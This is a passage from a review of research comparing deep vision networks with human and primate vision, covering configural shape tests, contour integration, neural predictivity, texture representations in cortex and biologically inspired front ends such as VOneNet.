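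Baker and colleagues then took six silhouettes that VGG-19 recognised: a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin. In one version they rearranged the parts but kept most of the local contours. In another they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. Ten students saw each version and wrote down what object they thought it showed.

| Silhouettes | VGG-19, right label in five guesses | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
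|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (24 other objects for the people) | 6 of 6 | 97% | 95% |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

(The 28% is the average of the results for the six objects. The paper's abstract gives the same figure, but its results section gives 23%, apparently by mistake.)

Six pictures are too few to establish Baker and colleagues' conclusion that these networks have no access to an object's global shape. They chose silhouettes that VGG-19 already recognised, which probably favoured objects with distinctive parts. Rearranging the parts also cut the probability of the right label by more than half on average, though it may have damaged some local contours too. The sawtooth edge added new contours as well as disrupting old ones, and the network often labelled the images as curly-haired dogs such as poodles, a mistake that a network using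 both the outline and its details could also make.

The human scores also need careful interpretation. All the participants remarked that the rearranged objects weren't real examples of their categories, so some may have recognised part of a violin but declined to call the whole picture a violin.

In 2022 Baker and James Elder, a vision researcher at York University, tried a milder rearrangement with animal silhouettes. They cut each animal across the middle, mirrored the lower half and rejoined the halves, so that a bear's head might face left while its legs faced right. According to EEDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, these "Frankensteins" confused people but not the networks. Baker's (2022) published data, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape*, also include whole and fragmented animals for comparison.

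This is better evidence than the six scrambled objects, because each half of the animal stays intact and only the relation between the halves changes. But Doshi and colleagues point out that mirroring doesn't change a symmetrical shape, such as an animal seen from the front, and that a plain silhouette can hide subtle changes in arrangement.

Writing an outline as a sum of waves also separates the whole from its details, because the low frequencies give the outline's coarse form. *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* reports that people are much more sensitive than networks to these low frequencies.

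### Two animals from the same sixteen patches

A scrambled object no longer looks like anything, so people and networks have no good answer to give. Doshi and colleagues avoided this problem with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square patches. For example, one set of patches forms a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, guided by a written description. Each step works as follows:

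1. The model predicts which noise to remove to make the image look more like a wolf.
2. The program rearranges the patches, and the model predicts which noise to remove to make the new arrangement look more like an elephant.
3. The program puts the patches of the second prediction back in the original order, adds the two predictions together and removes that noise.

Over many steps, the image comes to match both descriptions. All the descriptions specified black paint on a grey background, so that colour would be little help in identifying the object.

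The test uses 72 pairs of pictures showing nine animals. The configural shape score is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. Random guessing would score 1/81, or 1.2%. A classifier that looked at each patch separately and ignored its position would score zero because it would give the same answer to both pictures in a pair, though it could still name half of the pictures correctly.

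| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Configural shape score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | – | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained on images alone | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16, trained on images and text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14, trained on images and text | – | 77.8% |

The ordinary ViT-B/16 and the SigLIP model are transformers of about the same size with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but ViT-B/16 got 17 pairs right and SigLIP got 56. The best models did almost as well as people, who saw each picture for three-quarters of a second.

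Training on stylised images, training on images with tiny adversarial changes, and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals all raise the shape bias score, but they had little or no effect on the configural score. Across all 86 networks the two scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The configural score was the better predictor of how robust a network is to noise (a correlation of 0.81, against 0.62 for shape bias) and of how far it relies on the object instead of the background (0.76 against 0.32). Better-trained networks may do well on all these tests, so the correlations don't show that using configural shape makes networks robust.

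Small clues at the seams between neighbouring patches are not enough to solve the anagrams. BagNet can use such clues if they are up to 33 pixels wide, and it got only four pairs right. But the patches are 64 pixels wide, so a network could still use somewhat larger clues that span two patches, such as an ear beside an eye. A high score therefore shows that a network combines parts over some distance, though not necessarily across the whole animal.

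The style of the pictures may also matter. Models trained on web images have probably seen many more paintings than networks trained on ImageNet photographs. But low-scoring networks can often name one picture of a pair, so an unfamiliar style can't be the whole explanation. The ranking of the networks also stayed nearly the same on a larger set of 1,440 pairs.

### How the high-scoring networks combine distant parts

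In a vision transformer, patches of the image exchange information through attention. Doshi and colleagues restricted attention one layer at a time in DINOv2, which divides an image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches. When each patch could draw only on patches within two steps of it, the configural score fell sharply, with the largest drops in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when each patch could draw only on patches further away.

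They infer that the longer-range connections are both necessary and sufficient, but the two restrictions were far from equal. Only 13 of the 256 patches lie within two steps of a patch in the middle of the grid, counting the patch itself, so the first restriction removed about 95% of the available information and the second about 5%. The ordinary ViT-B/16 is a fairer comparison. Confining its attention to nearby patches disrupted it less, which suggests that it made less use of distant ones.

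Doshi and colleagues also compared how similarly networks represent different pictures. At every layer, ResNet-50 represented a wolf and an elephant more similarly when they were made from the same patches than when they were made from different ones. In EVA-CLIP, sharing patches affected this similarity in the early layers but made no difference by the end of the network. There, it represented two wolves made from different patches more similarly than a wolf and an elephant made from the same patches.

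A later paper, *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), separates what a network represents about a part from what it represents about that part's position. Networks with high configural scores keep precise information about position into their deeper layers, while their representation of each part includes more and more information from distant areas of the image. Removing this distant information in the middle layers makes the configural score fall sharply.

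### Objects drawn in fragments

People can recognise a pan from a drawing with most of its lines missing. A single fragment of a pan looks much like a fragment of anything else, so recognising the object depends heavily on where the fragments are. Psychologists use the term "contour integration" for joining separate fragments into a continuous line.

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues tested this with 50 people and 1,038 networks. They used 48 objects from 12 everyday categories and replaced the contours with dots or short line segments. The pictures had nine levels of detail, showing from 12% to 100% of the fragments that fit along the contour without overlapping. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of the 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

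Lonnqvist and colleagues scored the networks both on their ordinary ImageNet answers and on the answers from a new linear readout, which they fitted to 120 fragmented pictures, much as in last-layer retraining. The table gives approximate accuracies calculated from the lines they fitted to the results.

| Fragments shown | People | Networks with a new readout | Networks' ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
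| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

With very few fragments, people did no better than networks with a new readout, but extra fragments helped people about three times as much as they helped the networks. Lonnqvist and colleagues describe these networks as barely above chance at 35% of the fragments, but on their own line the networks' average accuracy is about four times chance.

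A few models did much better than the average. GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without any extra fitting. Among the other networks, accuracy rose with the number of training images (a correlation of 0.81), and only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. Computation per image mattered less (0.33), and architecture mattered least.

Both people and networks did better with segments than with dots. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this difference the integration bias and treat it as a measure of contour integration. A network that gets 60% right with segments and 50% with dots has an integration bias of 10 percentage points. The bias was larger in networks trained on more images (a correlation of 0.59), and networks with a larger bias also recognised more of the fragmented objects.

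The measure has two weaknesses. First, a dot marks only a position on the contour, while a segment also shows the contour's direction there, so a network could do better with segments without joining them. Second, a network that performs near chance with both kinds of fragment can't have a large bias, so some correlation between bias and accuracy is inevitable.

Lonnqvist and colleagues also trained small ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of its pictures. These networks acquired an integration bias, and their shape bias exceeded that of the network trained on stylised images, whose integration bias was barely half the human one. Learning to use fragments therefore seems to produce a preference for shape more readily than the reverse. However, the networks trained with fragments recognised ordinary colour pictures slightly less well.

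### Silhouettes, texture and inner detail in over 200 networks

In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a broader comparison in the journal *iScience*. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) reports that they tested people and more than 200 networks on 240 manipulated pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes, and others showed a texture, such as fur, without a contour. Others were filled with many small copies of an object, which kept the inner detail but destroyed the usual outline.

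No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions, and every network did worse than people when shown only silhouettes. Models also made some odd errors, such as mistaking manipulated pictures for crossword puzzles, according to Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle*.

Südostschweiz attributes the difference to networks' reliance on local detail and texture. The silhouette results fit that explanation but don't establish it, because silhouettes lack more than texture, as in *BareBones*. The pictures filled with small copies are also ambiguous evidence, because if each copy is a complete car, the picture still contains many small car outlines.

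Cutler and colleagues found a similar difference in their images without shading or shadows. Five of the best networks identified the shape in 35% of trials on average, while people identified it in 87%. But the tasks differed, because the researchers told only the people to name the shape.

These results may not conflict with the near-human scores of SigLIP and EVA-CLIP on the anagrams, because an anagram contains painted eyes, ears and fur as well as an outline. A network may use the arrangement of such parts and still fail on a silhouette, where it has to recognise the parts from their edges alone.

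### Architecture, training objective or data

Older convolutional networks, such as VGG-19 and ResNet-50, mostly ignore how an object's parts are arranged. SigLIP, EVA-CLIP and DINOv2 are exceptions on the anagrams, and GPT-4o is an exception on the fragmented objects. These four models differ from the older networks in several ways, so it is hard to say why they do better.

Architecture sets some limits. However it is trained, BagNet can't relate parts that are far apart. Many researchers expected contour integration to need connections that ordinary networks lack, because neuroscientists had linked it to sideways connections between neurons in V1. Lonnqvist and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Linsley and colleagues in which standard convolutional networks struggled to connect line segments across an image but a network with recurrent sideways connections learned to. However, the Kempner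 Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* describes later work in which purely feedforward networks also learned to join oriented fragments into outlines, so feedback is not essential, at least in principle.

Smaller design choices can still have a large effect. The best supervised version of ViT-B/16 that encoded patch positions relative to one another, instead of as fixed locations, scored above 50% on the anagrams, more than double the standard version's 23.6%. This makes sense if the task depends on spatial relations.

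Doshi and colleagues mainly credit the training objective. Part of DINOv2's training rewards the network for producing the same output from a small crop as from a much larger view of the same picture. A network that can infer the whole animal from an ear and part of a back will do well at this. A network trained on labels gains less from learning how the parts relate if fur alone is enough to predict the label.

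Lonnqvist and colleagues emphasise the amount of data instead. The two explanations are hard to separate, because models trained on images and text also tend to have the largest training sets. SigLIP learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, so its lead over the ordinary ViT-B/16 could come from its objective, its data or both. Lonnqvist and colleagues compared the effects of data, computation and architecture but didn't include the objective as a separate factor, so some of the effect they attribute to data may be due to the objective. GPT-4o's results can't separate the two explanations either, since OpenAI hasn't published its training data or architecture.

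The ResNet-18 experiment provides the most direct evidence about any of these causes, because only the training pictures changed. It shows that the kind of picture matters as well as the number. Lonnqvist and colleagues suggest that web photographs may be poor training material because photographers prefer a clear view of their subject, whereas people constantly see objects partly hidden behind others. Seeing objects from several sides may also matter. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports that networks trained on such views match people's accuracy in tests of three-dimensional shape.

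## Do more accurate networks see more like primates?

Two observers can each name 80% of the objects in a set of pictures but make their errors on different pictures, so accuracy alone can't show whether a network recognises objects the way people and monkeys do. Researchers also test whether a network tends to make errors on the same pictures as primates, and whether its internal activity predicts the activity of neurons in the ventral stream. In the early years of deep learning, more accurate networks were more like primates on both measures. Greater accuracy no longer comes with better predictions of neural activity, and may now come with worse ones.

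### The same pictures for people, macaques and networks

In *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior of Humans*, Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018) tested 1,472 people, five macaques and several convolutional networks on the same images. They rendered computer models of 24 objects at random positions, sizes and angles, and placed them on unrelated backgrounds so that the background gave no clue to the object. People and monkeys saw each image for a tenth of a second, then chose between the right object and one of the other 23. The networks kept their ImageNet training but received a new linear readout for the 24 objects.

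The researchers scored each picture by how well an observer could tell it apart from other objects:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

Here Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If people recognise one picture of a dog 90% of the time, and answer "dog" for 20% of the pictures of other objects, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. Rajalingham and colleagues then subtracted the average d′ for all pictures of the same object to measure how much easier or harder each picture was than others of that object.

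To compare two observers, they correlated these scores across pictures, then divided the correlation by √(r₁ × r₂) to correct for noise. Here r₁ and r₂ measure how well one half of each observer's trials predicts the other half. A perfect copy of the average person would score 1.

| Agreement with the pooled human answers | Which pairs of objects are hard | Which pictures are hard | Which pictures are hard against which alternative |
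|---|---|---|---|
| Five other people | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Five macaques | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Inception-v3, the most human-like network | above 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

The networks confused the same pairs of objects as people did, such as camels and dogs, and on this measure they agreed with people at least as well as the macaques did. On single pictures, they agreed with people less well than the macaques did. Based on the squared correlations, the macaques accounted for 59% of the predictable human variation and Inception-v3 for 38%.

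More accurate architectures agreed better with people on individual images, with a correlation of 0.97 between performance and agreement. But accuracy may not have been the cause. When Rajalingham and colleagues modified one architecture, Inception-v3, the correlation was only 0.35 and not statistically significant. They tried other readouts, extra training on millions of rendered images, and sampling the image more coarsely away from its centre, as the retina does. None of these changes significantly improved agreement with people, and training on rendered images alone reduced it.

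The networks also differed from humans in similar ways. The researchers removed the part of each network's scores that the human scores could predict, then compared what was left. Inception-v3 shared 70% of this remaining variation with networks of other architectures but only 39% with the macaques. Fine-tuning Inception-v3 on rendered images reduced its overlap with ordinary Inception-v3 networks to 57%, so the training images seem to have shaped these differences more than the architecture did.

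Other primates are close to people on this kind of test. *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* reports image-by-image correlations with people of 0.77 for macaques and 0.73 for marmosets, which are much smaller monkeys. (The images and the scoring differ from those in the table, so these figures aren't comparable with the networks' 0.62.)

### Error consistency

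Error consistency is a simpler measure that needs only a list of which pictures each observer got right. Two accurate observers will agree on most pictures by chance, because both are usually right. The measure, written κ, removes that expected agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers have accuracies p and q and their errors are unrelated, they should agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on a share pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of the pictures. For a person who gets 90 of 100 pictures right and a network that gets 80, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. At those accuracies, the actual agreement depends on how many pictures both get wrong.

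| Pictures both get wrong | Pictures both get right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 74% | 0 |
| 6 | 76 | 82% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 80 | 90% | 0.62 |

In the last row, the network makes every error the person makes, but κ is still well below 1 because the network also makes ten others. Unequal accuracy therefore limits how high κ can go. κ also doesn't depend on which wrong answers were given, so if a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a network calls it a clock, that counts as agreement.

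In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency to compare people with many networks on 17 sets of altered or unusual images. The best networks matched or exceeded people's accuracy on most of the sets, but they still misclassified different images than people did. The networks' errors were much more like one another's than like people's, even when their training methods differed, a pattern similar to the one Rajalingham and colleagues had found. In many cases, networks trained on far more data made more human-like errors.

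Training on language may affect which primate a network resembles. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three macaques on more than ten sorting rules, such as animate or inanimate and mammal or non-mammal. A monkey dragged each picture to one of two boxes and had to work out the rule from its rewards. The monkeys reached about 90% accuracy on the first rule within a week, after seeing each of 96 training pictures 10–20 times. They made human-like errors, most often on atypical pictures such as a coiled snake or a roast chicken, which counted as inanimate.

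The monkeys' successes and failures were closest to those of networks trained on images alone, while people's were closer to those of networks trained with language. For example, the monkeys could not extend the distinction between Eastern and Western cultural objects to new pictures, according to *How monkeys carve up the visual world*, a commentary on the study. Training a network on captions could therefore make it a better model of human sorting but a worse model of macaque sorting, and most of the neural recordings below come from macaques.

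### How well a network predicts neurons

Neural predictivity measures how well a network's activity predicts recorded neural responses to new images. Researchers usually compute it as follows:

1. They show a monkey a set of images and record each neuron's average response to each one.
2. They run the same images through a network and record the activity of one layer.
3. Using some of the images, they fit a linear formula for each neuron. Its predicted response is b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ, where the x's are the activities of the network's units and the w's are fitted weights.
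4. They use the formula to predict the neuron's responses to the remaining images and compare the predictions with the recordings.

Researchers repeat this fit for every layer and keep the best layer. A layer can have far more units than there are images, so they often compress its activity into a smaller set of numbers before fitting. If the predictions correlate at 0.71 with the predictable part of the responses, the network explains about half of that part's variance (0.71² ≈ 0.5). The test requires only that some weighted sum of units behaves like a neuron, not that any single unit does.

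Yamins and colleagues began this line of work in 2014, when they found that networks trained to classify objects responded to images in ways that matched neurons in IT cortex, and that better classifiers predicted the neurons better. Lindsey, in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, gives a correlation of 0.87 between the 2014 models' task performance and their match to neural data. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, recount that a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. Many researchers concluded that the ventral stream is organised around recognising objects. Later networks trained without labels also predicted neurons well, which weakened that inference.

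These results suggested that neuroscientists could rely on engineers to improve their models for them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) generalize the idea in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained on large and varied data converge on the same representation of the world, and that brains may share it because they face similar tasks and data.

Brain-Score is an online benchmark that tests models on private data from dozens of experiments on neurons and behaviour. Anyone can submit a model. The site also lists each model's accuracy on ImageNet, so users can see whether more accurate classifiers are still better models of the brain.

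### The reversal above 70% accuracy

Linsley and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were better at predicting Brain-Score's IT recordings, the same ones that Yamins and colleagues used, until accuracy reached about 70%. The best models at that level explained roughly half of the neural variance. Above it, more accurate networks predicted the neurons less well.

The shape of this curve partly reflects who submits models. Linsley and colleagues fitted their trend lines to the best-scoring models at each level of accuracy, and the trend turns at a recurrent network called VOneGRCNN-52e-full. Researchers may design such models to get a high Brain-Score, whereas the most accurate classifiers come mostly from engineers with other aims. The curve could therefore peak in the middle because neuroscientists have concentrated on models in that range.

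Linsley and colleagues' second test avoids this problem. They took hundreds of standard networks from a public library, all fine-tuned on ImageNet in the same framework, and compared them with recordings from the rear part of IT, made while monkeys looked at different places in natural images. Their group had already reported the reversal on these recordings in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023). Of the networks, 111 classified objects about as accurately as people and four did better. As accuracy rose, the match to the neurons again improved and then worsened, with the turn this time at a network called TResNet. EVA-02, one of the four that beat people, matched the neurons only as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019.

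Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data predicted neurons' activity better. Architecture, size and training data did not explain the differences in prediction among the more accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues take this to mean that the methods behind recent gains in accuracy are unrelated to those of primate vision. Alternatively, the more accurate networks' scores may be too similar for such an analysis to find a cause.

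Linsley and colleagues suspect that accurate networks have learned to use parts of the image that people ignore. To test this, they used an online game called ClickMe to map the parts people consider important. Players taught a virtual student to recognise an object by marking the parts of the picture that identified it. The researchers then computed attribution maps for each network, based on how strongly its answer would change with each pixel, and correlated the two maps for each image.

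As networks became more accurate, their agreement with the human maps first rose, then fell sharply. The best agreement came from a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, on images with tiny changes chosen to fool it, which accounted for about half of the variance in the human maps. More accurate networks relied more on features such as background textures and writing in the picture, so they seem to be using shortcuts again that larger datasets might have removed.

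But the maps may exaggerate the drift. Adversarial training tends to make a network's sensitivity to each pixel smoother across the image and easier to read, which would raise the correlation with hand-drawn regions even if the network relied on the same features as before. The players also marked what they thought would help a student, which may not be exactly what their own visual systems use.

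Other research finds a plateau instead of a decline. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, reports that Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) found neural similarity levelling off as training data increased, while similarity in behaviour kept improving. Mineault adds that networks have explained about half of the variance in IT for a decade. Neither a plateau nor a decline supports the hope that scaling up will produce better models of IT.

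Gokce and Schrimpf's gains in behavioural alignment and the growing disagreement with ClickMe maps may both be real, because a network can come to make errors on the same pictures as people while using different parts of those pictures.

Accuracy may be the wrong property to track. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, separated the similarities between objects in 162 networks' representations into dimensions, then counted how often each dimension recurred in other networks. Networks with more of the widely shared dimensions better predicted both macaque IT and human similarity judgements. The networks' accuracy, size, architecture, objective and training data did not explain which dimensions were widely shared.

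### Does a good prediction show a shared mechanism?

A model of the brain can score well on neural predictivity by using a shortcut. Suppose a neuron responds only to an object's outline, and a network represents only surface texture. Texture and outline are correlated in ordinary photographs, since furry things tend to have legs and ears. If the best estimate of the outline from the texture correlates at 0.7 with the true outline, the network will explain 49% of the neuron's variance, about as much as the best networks do. Neural predictivity is usually an i.i.d. test, so the new photographs contain the same correlation and won't expose the mistake. Wang (2025), in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*, raises the same concern about models that score close to the maximum possible.

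*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well, After Training and Fitting* found that very different architectures reached similarly high scores in human IT once they had been trained and fitted to the brain data. If these networks all score about the same, their scores can't show which of their mechanisms the brain uses. The scores may still be evidence that the brain shares what the networks have in common, a deep hierarchy of filters that each cover a small area.

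In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers and colleagues argue that benchmarks reward prediction on images in which many features vary together, so a model can score well by using features the brain doesn't use. They also argue that when psychologists vary one feature at a time, as in experiments on shape and texture, networks often don't behave like people. In their view, researchers should judge models by such experiments instead of by overall scores.

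Golan and colleagues replied in 2023 that deep networks are a language for expressing hypotheses about the brain, not a single hypothesis. On this view, a failed experiment counts against one combination of architecture, objective and data, and researchers can try another. DiCarlo and colleagues replied that a theory of vision has to work on actual images and that theories should be compared on a common set of tests. The experiments Bowers and colleagues favour could be added to that set.

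These replies defend building and scoring networks, but they do less to defend the step from a high score to a shared mechanism, which was the main target of the criticism. Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, argues similarly that a language model's match with brain activity can narrow down the possible mechanisms but can't identify one. According to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026), neuroscientists still disagree about whether models that predict brain responses will help explain how brains work.

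#### Controlling neurons

Controlling a neuron is a harder test of a network than predicting the neuron's response. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers used networks to design images meant to drive a neuron to 11 different firing rates, some far outside its usual range. They then showed the images to the monkey. These images differ from the photographs used to fit the model, so they test it out of distribution.

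*Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences* compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained version. The two predicted IT neurons' responses to natural images almost equally well, but they differed greatly in how well their images could control the neurons' firing. The adversarially trained network's images changed it precisely and reliably. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, likewise report that accurate prediction doesn't ensure control.

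#### Predicting the network from the brain

A network can also predict neurons well because it represents many things, including some that the brain ignores. Suppose a network has 100 independent features of equal variance, and a group of neurons represents only 10 of them. The network predicts the neurons perfectly, but the neurons can predict only 10% of the network's variance. Mineault describes a 2026 study by Muzellec and Kar that tested prediction in both directions and found that networks predict brains better than brains predict networks. Adversarially trained networks were easier to predict from the brain.

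This fits Hebart's finding of widely shared dimensions if those dimensions form a small core and many others each appear in only one network. Mineault explains a similar earlier result the same way.

Adversarially trained networks match ClickMe maps better, control neurons more effectively and are easier to predict from brain activity. The training may do this by removing networks' sensitivity to faint patterns that primates don't respond to. It had little effect on results with the visual anagrams, so it hasn't made networks recognize objects as wholes.

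#### When the picture stays the same

After someone watches movement in one direction for a while, a stationary object seems shifted. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object position*, used this illusion to test macaques and people. The position signalled by the monkeys' IT neurons shifted in the way that people reported, although the pixels were identical.

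Feedforward networks can't show this effect when they process each image separately, because the same pixels always produce the same activity. Recurrent and video networks can carry information over from earlier images, but they didn't show the effect either. All of these networks represented the object's position accurately. Their features shifted in a similar way only after the researchers applied a transformation taken from the recorded neurons.

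### Texture in the visual cortex

Many comparisons between networks and brains assume that the brain represents objects by shape, because people classify by shape. *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) casts doubt on this. The researchers made synthetic pictures that kept an object's complex features but scrambled their arrangement. People easily picked out the real object from among these pictures. The researchers then used brain scans of category-selective regions to simulate an observer doing the same task. These regions respond most to particular kinds of objects, such as faces. The simulated observer couldn't find the real object, and neither could ImageNet-trained networks. The same brain signals could predict how well people sorted the pictures into categories, so noise in the scans doesn't explain the failure.

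Recordings from individual sites in macaque IT support the same conclusion. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* used unfamiliar objects whose shape, texture and pose varied independently. Both shape and texture influenced the neurons, but texture was easier to decode from their activity. In a simulated matching task, the neural responses favored texture matches over shape matches about as strongly as networks did.

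Networks may predict brain activity so well because they and the cortex both represent textures. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people (EEG) as they viewed natural images, synthetic textures made from those images, and objects alone. The researchers could predict the brain's responses to the natural images equally well from a network's responses to the same images or to the textures. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) draws the broader conclusion in its title. It starts from the observation that networks that recognize objects better don't reliably predict brain activity better.

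Shared textures could explain the plateau. If the score mostly measures how well a network represents texture, a network that gets better at representing how parts are arranged will become more accurate without scoring higher. Linsley and colleagues instead attribute the plateau to networks moving towards features that primates don't use. The two explanations make different predictions about SigLIP and the other networks that did well on the anagrams. If the score mostly measures texture, these networks' use of configural shape should barely improve their predictions of IT.

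EEG evidence also allows another explanation for the match between networks and brain activity. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* found that a network's earlier layers predicted the EEG signal better than the later layers that specialise in naming objects. It attributed the match, about a tenth of a second after the picture appears, to separating objects from their surroundings. EEG combines signals from large parts of the brain, so it can't show what IT in particular represents.

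The ventral stream also varies in how texture-like it is. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, researchers used neurons' responses to guide two image generators towards pictures that made the neurons fire more. One generator tended to produce textures and the other whole objects. The balance shifted gradually towards the object generator further along the stream.

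Networks and people may also represent textures differently. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) found that three vision transformers were better than a convolutional network at predicting how well people recognise textures. The transformers' representations of textures were similar to one another, but not to the convolutional network's.

### From texture-like neurons to shape-based behaviour

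A brain area can represent texture more strongly than shape and still support decisions based on shape. Suppose 80 neurons respond to texture and 20 to shape, and an animal compares a sample with two new objects, one matching its texture and the other its shape. If every neuron counts equally, the texture match scores higher, 80 to 20. If the next area gives each shape neuron five times as much weight, the shape match scores higher, 100 to 80. The matching task in the macaque study measured which cue dominates the responses as a whole, so it doesn't show that shape is unavailable.

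This resembles the Waterbirds repair that retrained only the last layer. Similarly, Jagadeesh and Gardner found that adjusting the readout of people's category-selective regions for each image made it more sensitive to the natural arrangement of features. They suggest that these regions supply texture-like features that the brain can recombine to learn new objects. The macaque study also suggests that further processing, perhaps beyond IT, produces the preference for shape.

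Macaques can use shape. Zhang and colleagues trained monkeys to separate animate from inanimate things, and the monkeys were then 73–88% correct on control images that included black silhouettes, cartoons without natural textures and close-ups of animals without visible legs. They failed on "texforms", altered pictures that keep an object's intermediate features but are hard to recognise. If the monkeys had represented only texture, we would expect roughly the opposite result. But an animal's outline may be enough to choose between two categories, and none of the images put shape and texture in conflict.

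The extra processing could also happen later within the same areas. *Natural scene and object perception based on statistical image features* tested whether categories could be decoded from people's EEG while they viewed original pictures and synthetic versions that kept various image statistics. Scene categories could be decoded within 200 milliseconds. Object categories could be decoded only later, and only from the original pictures. Slower processing of arrangement would produce this result, but people could also categorise many of the synthetic objects accurately, so their brains must have held information that the EEG analysis missed.

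Part of the apparent conflict may arise because the preference for shape is well established in people, whereas the single-site recordings come from macaques. To find out how much of the preference arises after IT, researchers would need to record from monkeys' neurons while the monkeys choose between shape and texture.

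## Do biological architectures and infant-like visual experience narrow the gap?

A standard convolutional network differs from the primate visual system in structure and training. It learns all its filters from photographs, whereas neurons in V1 have well-studied preferences for stripes of particular widths and angles. Its training also starts with sharp, colourful pictures rather than the blurred, faded view of a newborn. Researchers have copied these features of biology to try to make networks more human-like. When a network improves, the biology may not be the reason, because noise, blur and extra variety in training often help networks anyway. The best evidence comes from comparisons with changes that have no biological basis, and from tests other than the cue-conflict images, whose scoring researchers dispute.

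### A model of V1 as the first stage

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first compared 30 existing networks. Those that better predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 tended to remain more accurate under adversarial attacks that used each network's own gradients to choose the changes to the image (a correlation of 0.85).

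They then built VOneNet by replacing the first stage of a standard network with a fixed model of V1, which has three steps:

- **Filters.** Each of 512 channels applies a Gabor filter, a patch of stripes that fades out towards its edges. The researchers drew each filter's angle, stripe width and size at random from distributions that earlier studies had measured in primate V1.
- **Simple and complex cells.** Half of the channels imitate simple cells, which pass on positive filter responses and set negative ones to zero. The other half imitate complex cells, which combine two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. When a striped pattern moves by a phase φ, the two filters respond with A cos φ and A sin φ. The sum of their squares is always A², so a complex cell responds to the stripes wherever they fall within its patch.
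- **Noise.** A real neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same image appears, with a variance about equal to the mean. VOneNet adds random noise of this kind. The researchers scaled the average response to 0.324 spikes, the typical count in 25 milliseconds, so the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324 = 0.57, which is larger than the response itself.

The later layers train on ImageNet as usual, and the noise stays on during testing. The table compares four versions of ResNet-50. The corrupted images come from ImageNet-C.

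| Training or architecture | Clean images | Corrupted images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 38.8% | 16.4% |
| VOneNet | 71.7% | 40.0% | 51.1% |
| Adversarial training | 62.4% | 32.3% | 52.3% |
| Training on stylised images and adversarial noise | 74.1% | 52.6% | 17.3% |

VOneNet was nearly as accurate as an adversarially trained network on attacked images, and more accurate on images that had not been attacked. But on corrupted images it was only 1.2 points more accurate than the standard network, while training on altered images improved accuracy by almost 14 points.

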